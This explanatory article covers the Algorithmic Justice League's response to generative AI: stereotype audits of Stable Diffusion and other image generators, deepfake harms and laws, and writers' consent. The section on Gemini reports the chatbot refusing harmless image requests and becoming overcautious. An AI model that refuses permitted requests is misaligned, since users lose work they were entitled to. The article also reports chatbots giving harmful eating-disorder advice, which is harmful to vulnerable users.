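# The Algorithmic Justice League's response to generative AI and large language models

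## How the Algorithmic Justice League came to generative AI

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) is a US nonprofit that campaigns against discrimination and other harms from artificial intelligence. Joy Buolamwini, a Ghanaian-American-Canadian computer scientist, founded it in 2016. It is based in Cambridge, Massachusetts, and combines research with film, poetry and public campaigns. It became known for exposing bias in software that analyzes faces. After OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, AJL also began working on generative AI, which learns patterns from large collections of examples to produce text, images, audio or video.

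Buolamwini traces her interest in the subject to software that failed to detect her own face. On the podcast *Design Matters*, she described programming a robot to play peekaboo for an undergraduate project at Georgia Tech around 2011. The robot did not detect her dark-skinned face, so she tested the program on a light-skinned roommate and had someone with light skin stand in for the demonstration. In a better-known episode, when she was a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), face detection software found her face only after she put on a white mask, according to Wikipedia's article *Algorithmic Justice League*. She attributes such failures to the "coded gaze", meaning the priorities and prejudices of the people who build a technology, as reflected in that technology. A short documentary of the same name about her experience premiered at the Museum of Fine Arts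 in Boston, according to the Algorithmic Justice League.

Buolamwini's master's thesis at MIT set out to test whether the problem in these two anecdotes was general across the industry. It grew into a paper with the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) first examined two collections of photographs that researchers used to test facial analysis software. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one collection and 86% of the other, based on the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatologists' classification of skin types. A product could therefore do well on tests like these and still fail often on darker faces. Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They used it to test commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese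 company Face++ that guess a person's gender from a photograph.

Buolamwini and Gebru reported errors separately for four groups, defined by gender and skin type together, instead of giving one overall score. The error rate reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but never exceeded 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. The test covered only gender classification, so it did not measure how often a police system will match a face to the wrong person. Its influence still went well beyond that task. In an email interview for TIME's *Joy Buolamwini* (2023), Buolamwini said that Microsoft, IBM and Amazon all stopped supplying facial recognition to law enforcement after her group's research. They did stop after it, but they acted in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, and the research was hardly the only pressure on them.

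### Classifiers and generators

A gender classifier takes a photograph and returns one of a fixed set of labels. Developers train it on labeled faces, adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. A generative system produces new content, such as text or images. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, trains on text and learns to estimate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. To answer a question, it picks a likely piece, adds it to the text and repeats this hundreds of times. An image generator makes pictures from a written description. Stable Diffusion, for example, learns to remove random noise that its developers have added to captioned pictures. To make a new picture, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided by the description.

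Classifiers and generators both learn patterns from training data, the examples a developer feeds them. In Democracy Now!'s *How AI Is Enabling Racism & Sexism* (2023), Buolamwini described the process as "Here's a face, here's a sentence, here's a whole book." A classifier trained on few dark-skinned faces tends to make more mistakes on them, whereas a generator can repeat any associations in its data, including stereotypes. Generators also need far more data. *Generating Harms*, a 2024 report by Fergusson, Geoghegan and colleagues for the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, quotes a federal estimate that a language model with 500 billion internal numbers would need 11 trillion pieces of text. Developers get such quantities by copying much of the web with little selection. An auditor can count a gender classifier's errors by checking its answers against labels.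 A request for "a doctor" has no single correct picture, so the auditor has to generate many and compare the mix with some standard, such as the actual share of women among doctors, and people can reasonably disagree about the standard.

### From the Biden roundtable to the harm pages

In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared, President Biden met a group of AI experts and critics, including Buolamwini, in San Francisco. The meeting was private, so what is known of her part in it comes largely from her. Beforehand she posted that she wanted to discuss harms already affecting people who seek mortgages, housing or medical treatment, or whose employers monitor them. Afterward she told Democracy Now! that she was hopeful, because the conversation had started with people such as Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested in 2020 after a false face match. She discussed generative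 AI mainly when she recalled that others at the meeting were excited about AI in education and that she had objected to how companies built the models involved.

Much of the rest of the interview was about airports. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) was then scanning travelers' faces at 25 of them, and AJL had just opened an online scorecard where passengers could describe their experiences. Buolamwini also urged the administration to make the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a nonbinding 2022 White House document, binding on federal agencies. TIME similarly reported that she raised facial recognition and other biometrics in policing, education and health care at the roundtable. Although the chatbot boom was under way, she used the meeting with the president mostly to press a case she had been making for years.

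Her book *Unmasking AI*, published in October 2023, follows her path from student to campaigner and argues that harms already happening should take priority over existential risk, the risk that AI destroys humanity or permanently ruins its future. The book gives less attention to generative AI. On its *Harms Resources* page, the Algorithmic Justice League refers readers to seven pages of chapter 9 for examples of harm from deepfakes (AI-made audio, video, images or text that falsely present a person or event as real).

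The first campaign by the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) aimed at generative AI seems to have been #MyWorkMyRights, which it launched in 2024. AJL uses the *#MyWorkMyRights* page to demand consent, compensation, control and credit for writers whose work companies use as training data. It apparently added a set of pages on specific harms later that year, judging by their place in its online library. AJL's *Share Your Story. Spark Change* page introduces eight areas: deepfakes, education, employment, finance, health care, housing, surveillance and transportation. Only the summaries for deepfakes and employment mention AI-generated content or generative systems. The other six concern software that scores, sorts or watches people, the kind of system AJL had worked on from the start. The page presents a deepfake victim and a tenant rejected by a screening program as having the same sort of grievance,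 which fairly reflects how AJL thinks about generative AI.

The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) turned to chatbots themselves at the end of 2025, when it announced Megan Garcia as the first recipient of its $5,000 Global AI Justice Award. Garcia is a lawyer who has campaigned on the dangers of chatbot companions since the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. AJL's press release of December 16 (Algorithmic Justice League, 2025) places the ceremony on that day, but the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Dr. Joy Buolamwini Concludes Global 'Coded Bias' World Tour* (2026) dates it to February 27, 2026, so AJL may have postponed it. The award resembles the earlier Gender Shades Justice Award, which was also worth $5,000 and first went to Robert Williams, who had also spoken out after being harmed by an AI system.

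### The harm form and the taxonomy

AJL began collecting people's stories before ChatGPT existed. One of its older projects, Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms (CRASH), aimed to design tools that ordinary people could use to report problems with automated systems. In 2023, Buolamwini told TIME that AJL was building a reporting platform because people harmed by AI had few places to go. In March 2024, she received a $100,000 prize, which AJL planned to spend on its general operations, including the platform and the airport work, according to the Algorithmic Justice League's *Dr. Joy Wins The 2024 NAACP–Archewell Foundation Digital Civil Rights Award* (2024).

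Anyone can use the form on the Algorithmic Justice League's *Harm Report* page to describe harms, biases or "triumphs" involving AI. AJL promises an answer within 48 hours on weekdays and 72 at weekends, and it suggests that people who need a lawyer try their state's office of the American Civil Liberties Union. AJL's *AI Deepfakes* page also leads to this form, and there is a separate version for writers. Such a form can bring in cases and witnesses, but it can't measure how common a harm is because people choose whether to report. By September 2023 hundreds of travelers had told AJL about airport face scans, and AJL later published a study of travelers' experiences, *Comply To Fly?*. AJL's research list contains nothing similar on writers or victims of deepfakes.

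The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) also already had principles that it presents as applying to any technology. It asks for "affirmative consent", meaning that people knowingly opt in and lose nothing if they decline; continuing oversight by independent outsiders; and redress, meaning a working way for a harmed person to contest a decision and be made whole. In generative AI, consent applies well to a novelist whose books a company has copied for training. Redress is harder to apply, because AJL's examples are a wrongly refused welfare check and a job application that a biased system may have thrown out, and in the novelist's case there is no decision to reverse.

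Buolamwini's taxonomy of algorithmic harms also reached generative AI through EPIC. *Generative AI's Impact & Paths Forward* (Fergusson, Fitzgerald et al., 2023), which EPIC announced on May 23, 2023 (EPIC, 2023), lists the taxonomy's categories as loss of opportunity, economic loss and social stigmatization. Social stigmatization includes loss of liberty, increased surveillance and the reinforcement of stereotypes. The report cites the *Gender Shades* paper and its website as the origin, so the taxonomy comes from the work on facial analysis. The report combines it with a list of privacy harms by the legal scholars Danielle Citron and Daniel Solove, and sorts the effects of each misuse under the combined headings. For instance, a scam that uses a cloned voice causes economic loss, and a fabricated story about a person causes stigma and damages relationships.

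The sequel of May 2024 largely kept this scheme and extended it to elections and privacy. For elections, Fergusson and colleagues added a heading of their own, "societal" harm, to cover the loss of trust in government and voting. Fake political content can harm a whole public without a particular victim, and neither of the older lists had an obvious place for such harm. In June 2024 EPIC (2024) still recommended both lists to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency then drafting guidance on generative AI, as foundations for its research. The recommendation is good evidence that a fellow advocacy group found Buolamwini's categories useful, but it does not show whether the agency adopted them.

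### How much of AJL's work concerns generative AI

Little of the work that the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) lists on its website is about generative AI. Its *Policy/Advocacy* page has 17 entries, most of them about facial recognition, and only #MyWorkMyRights is about generative AI. In December 2025, its *Our Library* page held about a hundred items, of which three mentioned generative AI, ChatGPT or deepfakes in their title or description. These were #MyWorkMyRights, a press article on biometric privacy, and a television segment by the comedian John Oliver. These counts are crude because they cover only what AJL chose to list, not the staff time or money it spent, and they miss interviews in which Buolamwini talked about chatbots under a broader title. Still, a more careful count would probably also find that most of AJL's work is about other subjects.

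AJL has not made generative AI the focus of its public messaging either. In August 2026 the Algorithmic Justice League's home page still featured *Coded Bias*, the 2020 documentary about Buolamwini's research, and the group's campaign against airport face scans. The opening text on the page was about AI in hiring, medical treatment and police investigations. The TSA had face scans at 25 airports in mid-2023 and by 2025 was expanding them to more than 430, and AJL called for a halt. Buolamwini also spent about a year touring internationally with *Coded Bias* for its fifth anniversary, with stops including Paris and Nairobi.

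AJL scheduled a livestreamed masquerade in Boston for November 14, 2026, to mark its tenth anniversary. The program announced in *AJL Decade of Impact Masquerade* included a performance by Buolamwini, a new Global AI Justice Award for "public pushback against algorithmic harm", and a keynote by the sociologist Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights at the White House. No item on the program was specific to generative AI.

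The gap is clearest in research. As of August 2026, the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL) listed nine research items, from *Gender Shades* to *Comply To Fly?*, and none tests a language model or an image generator. No AJL audit of a generative model comparable to *Gender Shades* was found elsewhere. The group has relevant expertise, since three of the nine items are about how outsiders should audit AI systems or reward people who find harm in them. But a generative counterpart to *Gender Shades* would require giving the same requests to several companies' products many times, classifying the people in the results by gender and skin type, and publishing the figures for each company. Researchers outside AJL have done this kind of measurement.

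## Stereotypes in chatbots and image generators

Days after the Biden meeting in June 2023, Joy Buolamwini explained to Democracy Now! how bias gets into generative AI. Developers train models on enormous numbers of texts and images, which include stereotypes and abuse that people have put online. The models learn those patterns along with the useful ones, "the good, the bad and the ugly" in her words, and can repeat the stereotypes in the text and images they generate.

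In *Dr. Joy Buolamwini wants AI to see everyone*, an episode of the podcast *Pioneers of AI*, Buolamwini described how data collection for facial analysis went wrong. Researchers used photographs of public figures, who are mostly men because men hold most political offices. She calls such traces of inequality "power shadows". Researchers also ran face detection software on images from the web and kept only those in which it found a face. The software missed darker faces more often, so fewer of them ended up in the collection.

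According to Bloomberg's *Humans Are Biased. Generative AI Is Even Worse* (2023), the image generator Stable Diffusion learned from LAION-5B, a set of more than 5 billion captioned images that a program collected from the web without human selection. The set included violence, hate symbols and pornography, though Stable Diffusion's developer, Stability AI, says it filtered out the pornography.

Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, appeared with Buolamwini on the panel WIRED's *AI Horizons* (2023) and gave an example of a system learning the wrong association. At Microsoft, Mitchell had given an experimental captioning system photographs of an oil plant explosion that injured 30 workers, and the system described the scene as a beautiful view. Its training data had been full of pretty sunsets, so it had learned to associate purple and pink skies with beauty.

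Buolamwini also objected to how companies build and clean their data. She told Democracy Now! that companies with well-known models were not sharing their training data, which keeps outsiders from checking it for stereotypes. She added that the people who label toxic material were earning one or two dollars an hour for traumatic work. Developers use such labels to train filters. Her description fits the Kenyan workers who labeled graphic descriptions of abuse and violence for an OpenAI contractor at less than $2 an hour, as TIME had reported that January. In August 2026, Democracy Now! ran a story on Venezuelans who train AI systems "for pennies".

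She concluded that "we need a start-over" but did not explain in the interview what that would involve. Low pay does not in itself put stereotypes into a model, and her criticism of it would apply even to an unbiased chatbot if underpaid workers had cleaned its data.

### Bloomberg's test of Stable Diffusion

Bloomberg reporters Dina Bass and Leonardo Nicoletti, not AJL, ran the image-generator test that Buolamwini cites. They had Stable Diffusion make 300 pictures for each of 17 prompts, 5,100 in all. Seven prompts named jobs that usually pay well in the US, such as judge and CEO, and seven named low-paying ones, such as cashier and fast-food worker. The other three were "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". Bloomberg chose Stable Diffusion because its underlying model is open to inspection, unlike those of its main competitors.

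Bloomberg classified skin tone by averaging the color of the facial skin in each picture and matching it to one of the six Fitzpatrick types, counting types 1 to 3 as lighter and 4 to 6 as darker. Reporters judged gender by eye because software often mistakes women of color for men, a problem *Gender Shades* had documented.

The pictures showed almost three men for every woman. Lighter-skinned men were the majority in the pictures of every high-paying job. About 3% of the judges pictured were women, compared with 34% of US judges. About 70% of the fast-food workers pictured had darker skin, although 70% of US fast-food workers are White. The model was about right on the skin tone of CEOs and lawyers, showing lighter skin in over 80% of pictures for jobs where over 80% of workers are White.

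The "inmate" pictures illustrate amplification. More than 80% of the 300 pictures showed people with darker skin. Bloomberg compared this with Federal Bureau of Prisons figures, which show that people of color make up less than half of prisoners. Pictures matching that share would have included fewer than 150 darker-skinned inmates, but the model produced more than 240.

Bloomberg suggests that the five-to-one ratio may reflect states imprisoning Black Americans at nearly five times the rate of White Americans. But that rate is per person, and there are about four times as many White Americans as Black Americans. The numbers of Black and White prisoners are therefore roughly equal, so the five-to-one ratio in the pictures is still an exaggeration.

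It is uncertain how much the images of inmates exaggerate the share of prisoners who are people of color. As Bloomberg acknowledges, skin tone is not race, and a face with type 4 skin could belong to someone whom the prison statistics count as White. The Federal Bureau of Prisons also runs only the federal prisons, which hold a small minority of US prisoners, and it records Hispanic origin separately from race, so "less than half" probably leaves out many Hispanic prisoners. If the model draws inmates in dim cells, their average skin color will also come out darker. The result for judges is firmer, because Bloomberg compared the gender of the generated judges with that of real judges and the gap is very large.

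Buolamwini discussed the test in November 2023 on the Fresh Air episode *Remembering First Lady Rosalynn Carter* (2023). She said she had once thought of AI as a mirror of society but now saw "a kaleidoscope of distortion". She gave the judges as an example, saying that women had already made some progress in the courts but that most of that progress was missing from the model's output.

### Can the training data explain the bias?

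One possible reason a model would exaggerate the skew in its training data, rather than just reproduce it, is that a generator favors typical pictures. If two thirds of the judges in its data are men and it draws the most typical judge every time, it will draw a man every time.

In *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) compared 10,000 pictures that a later version, Stable Diffusion XL, made for "a photo of a person" with a sample of 88,714 images from its training data. Men and women were equally common in the sample, but men appeared in 65% of the generated pictures. White people made up 63% of the sample but only 47% of the generated pictures. They conclude that the data cannot fully explain the model's biases. That conclusion may be premature, because they compared a broad sample with the response to a single phrase.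 If captions that contain the word "person" tend to go with pictures of men, the male skew could still come from the data.

AlDahoul and colleagues also had the model make 10,000 pictures for each of 32 professions. White was the most common race in 21 of the 25 professions they discuss most closely, while most cleaners and security guards were Black. About 90% of the pictures for 16 professions, including doctor and professor, showed men, while nurses and secretaries were mostly women. None of the pictures for the prompt "terrorist" showed a White person.

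Counts of this kind don't measure stereotypes about how people look. The same model drew nearly all Middle Eastern men with beards and traditional clothes, so including more Middle Eastern men in its pictures would also have repeated the stereotype more often. Researchers at the University of Washington noticed that Stable Diffusion sexualized some women of color, especially Latin American women. Software that detects sexual content scored a Venezuelan woman at 0.77 and a British woman at 0.16.

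### What has improved since

Newer versions of Stable Diffusion have not become steadily fairer. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, gave four versions the same prompts for 20 occupations and compared the 2,000 pictures from each with US workforce statistics.

| Stable Diffusion version | Pictures of men | Women's share compared with the workforce | Pictures of White people |
|---|---|---|---|
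| 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 points too low | 56.7% |
| 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 points too low | 57.1% |
| XL | 81.0% | 31.2 points too low | 60.7% |
| 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 points too low | 62.0% |

The newest of the four, 3 Medium, drew teachers and social workers as men about 45% of the time, while the older versions drew mostly men. But 98% of its pilots were men, compared with 80 to 88% in earlier versions, and the share of White people rose with every version. Women make up 48% of US scientists, but no more than 18% of the scientists drawn by any of the four versions. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025), which used a different measure, also found only marginal improvement from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to 3.5, and more bias in models specialized for art and animation.

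Gupta and Brown's result for social workers conflicts with Bloomberg's. They found that 71 to 80% of the social workers from the three older versions were men, while Bloomberg's reporters found that most of theirs were darker-skinned women. Different prompts or versions may explain this. The software Gupta and Brown used to classify gender may also have mistaken some darker-skinned women for men, since social workers were the least White group in their pictures. When one of them checked 50 pictures by hand, the software had classified 48 correctly, but that sample is too small to show how accurate it was for a single occupation.

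Commercial products have strong defaults too. Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, tested Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 with four neutral prompts, such as "a person, photorealistic", and collected 1,600 pictures from each product. Classification software labeled about 96% of Gemini's people and 97% of GPT's as White. It labeled none of Gemini's people as Black. Gemini's people were 94% women, while GPT's were 71% men. GPT's results depended heavily on wording, with men drawn 99% of the time for "a human being" but only 27.5% of the time for "someone". A male default is therefore not inevitable, though Balestri did not investigate what the two companies had done differently.

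In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) also found systematic gender and ethnicity bias in five image generators, including DALL-E 3 and Midjourney 6.1. People's ratings of bias agreed only partly with the standard measures.

In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 image generators released between 2022 and 2026, using prompts that named a race or nationality but never mentioned looks. They scored the faces with software that predicts how people would rate their attractiveness. On both main measures, every generator's White faces scored higher than its Black and Nigerian faces. Bias in the scoring software cannot account for the whole gap, because on one measure White faces led Black faces by 0.23 standard deviations in photographs of real people and by 0.61 in generated pictures.

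The software also scored generated faces in general as more attractive than real ones, though this gap shrank from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations over successive Midjourney versions. But when Alvero and colleagues asked people to rate the faces, the gap grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points on a seven-point scale, so a company that relied on the software alone would have reported an improvement that its users did not see.

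Race can affect a chatbot's output even when nobody mentions it. In research by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues that Alvero and colleagues cite, language models responded more negatively to African American English and made less favorable judgments about its speakers' employment and criminality. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) is closer to the picture tests, examining the race and gender of the fictional workers that language models invent for 41 occupations. The two approaches detect different problems, since a chatbot could invent a balanced set of workers and still treat a real user worse because of their dialect.

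Experiments also provide evidence that biased pictures affect the people who see them, the last step in Buolamwini's account. In a survey experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues, racial and gender bias fell among people who saw inclusive AI-generated faces and rose among those who saw non-inclusive ones. Labeling the faces as AI-generated made no clear difference. Alvero and colleagues had 570 people rate job applicants. Those who had first seen very attractive generated faces gave real applicants lower ratings and advanced fewer of them to interviews. Both experiments measured immediate reactions, so they cannot show how long the effects last.

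### Gemini's overcorrection

Google's attempt to counter such defaults backfired in February 2024. Users who asked its Gemini chatbot for pictures of Nazi-era German soldiers got Black and Asian people in uniform, and requests for America's Founding Fathers also produced people of color. Gemini refused some requests for pictures of White people. Google soon stopped it from making pictures of people. Prabhakar Raghavan, a senior vice president, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and was refusing harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature that August.

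An image generator can reasonably show a varied set of doctors when the prompt leaves race open, but a correction for stereotypes also has to recognize prompts that don't, such as one about soldiers in 1943 Germany. AlDahoul and colleagues built a version of Stable Diffusion XL that could easily miss this difference. They trained 12 variants, one for each combination of six races and two genders, and had the system pick among them at random to match whatever mix the user wanted. This brought women and men close to parity across the professions and attributes they tested, but a user who asked for an equal mix of wartime German soldiers would presumably get one.

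Two years after the episode, Balestri found the opposite problem in a newer Gemini model, which generated almost only White people in response to neutral prompts. Google may have weakened its correction, or the new model may have had different training.

### Why better data would not satisfy Buolamwini

Buolamwini learned from facial recognition that making a system more accurate can make it more dangerous. She told Pioneers of AI that IBM responded quickly to *Gender Shades* and improved its product, but that the press soon reported on IBM working with New York police on tools to search surveillance video for people by features such as hair color. She said on Design Matters that the question therefore had to be "what kind of technologies do we want in society in the first place?" The same reasoning applies to drawing suspects with image generators, because even a perfectly balanced generator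 would invent the face. Bloomberg raised the possibility that police would use them this way, and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane told its reporters that this should be banned outright because it has no scientific basis.

She does not think more diverse teams are enough either. She told Pioneers of AI that although she is Black, the art project she built failed to detect her own face because she had used ready-made code. Companies reuse image generators in much the same way. By mid-2023, users of the design service Canva had made 114 million images with Stable Diffusion, according to Bloomberg, so any bias in the model could reach people who had never heard of Stable Diffusion.

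Fixes for bias also spread slowly. At Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, Buolamwini said that carmakers recall defective models, whereas AI companies announce that they have fixed a bias while the flawed models stay in use. Gupta and Brown describe a similar "deployment gap". Stable Diffusion XL was the most biased of the four versions they tested and is one of the most widely used. In a 2024 talk at Salesforce, a business software company, Buolamwini argued that companies should therefore treat bias as a continuing process rather than a defect to repair once.

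She also asks whether a system does what its makers promise. Her examples are mostly chatbots, and removing stereotypes from the training data would have done little to prevent the harms she describes. On Design Matters, she said the National Eating Disorders Association used a chatbot to replace helpline workers who were trying to unionize, then had to shut it down within about a week because it gave advice known to make eating disorders worse. At Salesforce, she spoke about the suicides of a 14-year-old boy in the US and a man in Belgium after long exchanges with chatbots. She asked the company to tell users clearly that they are dealing with AI, and she called it dangerous to claim that an AI companion can solve loneliness.

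### PaidLeave.ai

Buolamwini does not reject chatbots altogether. On the WIRED panel in December 2023, she praised PaidLeave.ai, which helps people in the US find out whether they can take paid leave from work. *A new tool supported by OpenAI's Sam Altman will help parents* (Hinchliffe and Abrams, 2023) reports that Moms First, a nonprofit led by Reshma Saujani, launched the chatbot on December 5 with OpenAI's support. Buolamwini liked that users no longer had to search through PDFs and could ask questions they might be afraid to ask a person, particularly if they were immigrants or feared retaliation.

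The chatbot addresses the low use of paid family leave. In the 10 states that then offered it, as few as 2% of eligible people used it, Saujani said in Axios' *"We need aspirational AI," Girls Who Code founder Reshma Saujani says* (2024). The chatbot uses OpenAI's GPT-4 to interpret questions, translate them and work out what the person may be eligible for, according to People of Color in Tech (2023). It then emails the user a plan with the necessary forms. It does not keep the conversation, which limits the privacy risk for the users Buolamwini had in mind.

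It is harder to say whether PaidLeave.ai works. Buolamwini had only just read about it when she praised it. Moms First (2024) announced a national expansion the following September, and its partner McKinsey credits the launch with a 25% rise in Google searches for paid leave. More searches do not mean that more families received money or that the chatbot's answers were correct. Accuracy is a serious concern with this kind of tool. A TIME article described PaidLeave.ai as building on the success of New York City's MyCity chatbot for businesses, which later made news for giving bad legal advice (SHRM, *NYC AI Chatbot Gives Faulty Legal Advice, Prompting Review*).

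PaidLeave.ai is also hard to reconcile with her call to start over. It uses GPT-4, and OpenAI has not disclosed that model's training data, a practice she had criticized on Democracy Now! six months earlier. She did not mention the model on the panel, so it is unclear whether she thought the benefit to parents outweighed that objection or had not considered it.

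## Consent over faces, voices and creative work

Buolamwini objects to training data being used without permission, as well as to bias in it. In Nabiha Syed's *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, an interview that the news outlet The Markup published in November 2023, she explained that the software she tested for *Gender Shades* could only analyze a face, while generative AI can imitate a face or a voice well enough to make what she calls a biometric clone. She therefore wants "biometric rights", meaning legal control over the use of one's face, voice and other bodily data. She also discussed artists and writers, whose copyrighted work companies had used without permission or payment.

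Buolamwini calls both cases exploitation because someone takes what belongs to a person and profits from it without asking. She had a personal reason to connect them, because she had just recorded her first audiobook and had joined both the Authors Guild and the National Association of Voice Actors. A company that clones a narrator's voice takes something that is both part of her body and how she earns her living.

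The comparison fits a novelist less well. Anyone who knows Buolamwini could recognize a clone of her voice, but a novel is one of millions of texts in a training set and may leave no visible trace in what the chatbot writes. US law also treats voices and written works separately. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let two voice actors continue with state-law claims against the company Lovo over clones of their voices, but dismissed most of their copyright claims because copyright protects a recording, not the voice itself.

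The Algorithmic Justice League's website groups its campaign for writers with its campaigns against face scans under the slogan "fight back against coerced consent". The slogan fits #NoFaceNoCase, AJL's campaign against the IRS's use of the identity service ID.me, because people who refuse the service may lose access to benefits they need, but it fits the writers less well because AI companies never asked for their consent.

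### Five uses of deepfakes

The Algorithmic Justice League lists five misuses of deepfakes. The first is political falsehood, in which someone fabricates a politician's words or a news report. In January 2024, for example, a robocall used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage New Hampshire Democrats from voting in their primary. Biden had not consented, but the call targeted voters. Giving Biden biometric rights would protect those voters only if he chose to enforce them.

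Fake digital twins, the second misuse, fit the idea of biometric rights best. Buolamwini's example is the actor Tom Hanks, who found in 2023 that an advertisement was using an AI version of him to sell a dental plan. She took the case as proof that fame is no protection, though Hanks's fame did let him warn millions of followers. Someone less famous might never learn that such an advertisement existed.

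Explicit deepfakes put a person's face on a nude body. AJL recommends *Another Body*, a documentary about a college student who discovered that a classmate had made an explicit deepfake of her. The harm doesn't depend on deceiving anyone, so labeling the image as fake does little for the victim.

The fourth misuse is identity fraud, in which criminals use deepfakes to get past facial recognition systems. This misuse is the closest to AJL's older work. A bank that accepts a face as a password gives thieves a reason to copy faces, and a customer whose face is copied cannot change it as she could a password.

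In romance scams, the scammer may use a stranger's face or an invented one. The main victim is the person who sends money, whose own likeness is usually not involved. Stronger rights over faces and voices would therefore do little for Kate, the 69-year-old widow in AJL's example, who lost $39,000.

### The $650 million figure

AJL adds that, according to the FBI, Americans lost over $650 million to similar scams "that use deepfaked images of people". The figure matches the $652,544,805 in losses to "confidence/romance" fraud listed in the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report*. But that category covers all such fraud, with or without AI, including scams in which the caller pretends to be a grandchild in trouble. The FBI did not count AI-related cases separately that year, so its report cannot support AJL's claim.

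The trend doesn't fit the claim neatly either. Losses in this category fell by about a third between 2021 and 2023, while generative AI was spreading, but have since risen sharply, to $929 million in 2025.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) attributes just over $19 million of the 2025 romance scam losses, about 2%, to scams with a likely AI link. Some of those scammers used chatbots to write their messages and may not have faked any images. PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025* points out that the count depends on victims mentioning AI. Victims may not notice a good fake, so the true figure is probably higher. Even if the FBI had missed nine cases in ten, AI would account for only about a fifth of the losses. AJL is right that scammers use deepfakes this way, but its figure greatly exaggerates the losses known to involve them.

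### Deepfake laws in December 2026

AJL's page is also out of date on the law. It presents the DEFIANCE Act as potentially the first federal law against harmful deepfakes, but Congress has since passed the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. That law bans knowingly publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including AI-made ones, and makes doing so a crime. Since May 2026, platforms have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

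The DEFIANCE Act would add a right to sue. The Senate first passed it in 2024, as AJL notes, but the House did not act before that Congress ended. The Senate passed a new version on January 13, 2026, according to Semblen's congressional position tracker, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026). Victims could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared an explicit deepfake of them without consent, or who requested and received one. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. Victims would have ten years to sue and could use a pseudonym. This comes close to what AJL means by redress, at least where the victim can identify someone who can pay.

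The House had still not voted on the bill when the media personality Paris Hilton returned to the Capitol on November 17 to press for it, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026). The digital rights group Fight for the Future warns on its campaign page *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again in the next Congress if the House does not vote before its December break.

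The NO FAKES Act is broader and closer to Buolamwini's biometric rights. It would create a federal intellectual property right in a person's voice and likeness, according to McDermott's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on June 18, 2026, but it must still pass both chambers. Platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person shown had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). In effect, the bill would treat a face somewhat as copyright treats a book, which is the connection Buolamwini draws.

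That breadth worries some civil liberties groups. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Trendacosta (2026) argues in *Tell Congress* that the bill would add a layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms. A platform that risks liability has reason to take down parodies as well as frauds. Fight for the Future, by contrast, supports the DEFIANCE Act partly because the act is specific enough not to affect other speech.

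Since December 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Banning these tools can prevent images from being made, whereas lawsuits and removal requests come after the images exist. None of these measures does much about romance scams, which are already illegal as fraud.

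### What the four Cs would require

For creative work, Buolamwini and AJL demand consent, compensation, control and credit. AJL does not spell out what each term would require, but the practical demands on a developer are fairly clear. Buolamwini told Syed that she had raised creative rights with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. She also wants investors and startups to adopt "know your data" policies, which would mean checking where training data came from.

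- **Consent** means asking before copying a work, and leaving it out if the creator refuses or does not answer.
- **Compensation** means paying for the use, including for works that the developer has already copied.
- **Control** means letting creators set conditions, such as allowing a model to learn from a novel but not to imitate its author on request. If creators can also withdraw, the developer must record which works went into which model, and may have to retrain it.
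- **Credit** means at least publishing a list of the works used. Naming the sources of a particular answer is much harder, because a language model's internal numbers blend what it learned from a vast number of texts.

Buolamwini told Syed that artists should have control "from the beginning, not as an afterthought". Yet the Algorithmic Justice League recommends Have I Been Trained among its employment resources, a service that lets people check whether their work is in training data and add it to a "Do Not Train" registry. The registry gives artists control only as an afterthought, because it applies only to future training, depends on developers choosing to respect it, and counts creators who have never heard of it as willing. It also conflicts with AJL's principle of affirmative consent. AJL takes the same approach at airports, where it wants face scans halted but meanwhile tells travelers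 how to opt out. The registry is a reasonable stopgap, though AJL could say more plainly that it falls short of what AJL demands.

### #MyWorkMyRights and the Authors Guild letter

On the #MyWorkMyRights page, the Algorithmic Justice League asks writers whether AI has taken their job, demoted them from writer to copy editor, or trained on their work without permission. It invites them to tell their story on a version of its harm form and to post a short video about what most scares and excites them about the future of art and AI. It also asks them to sign an open letter from the Authors Guild, the largest professional organization for US writers.

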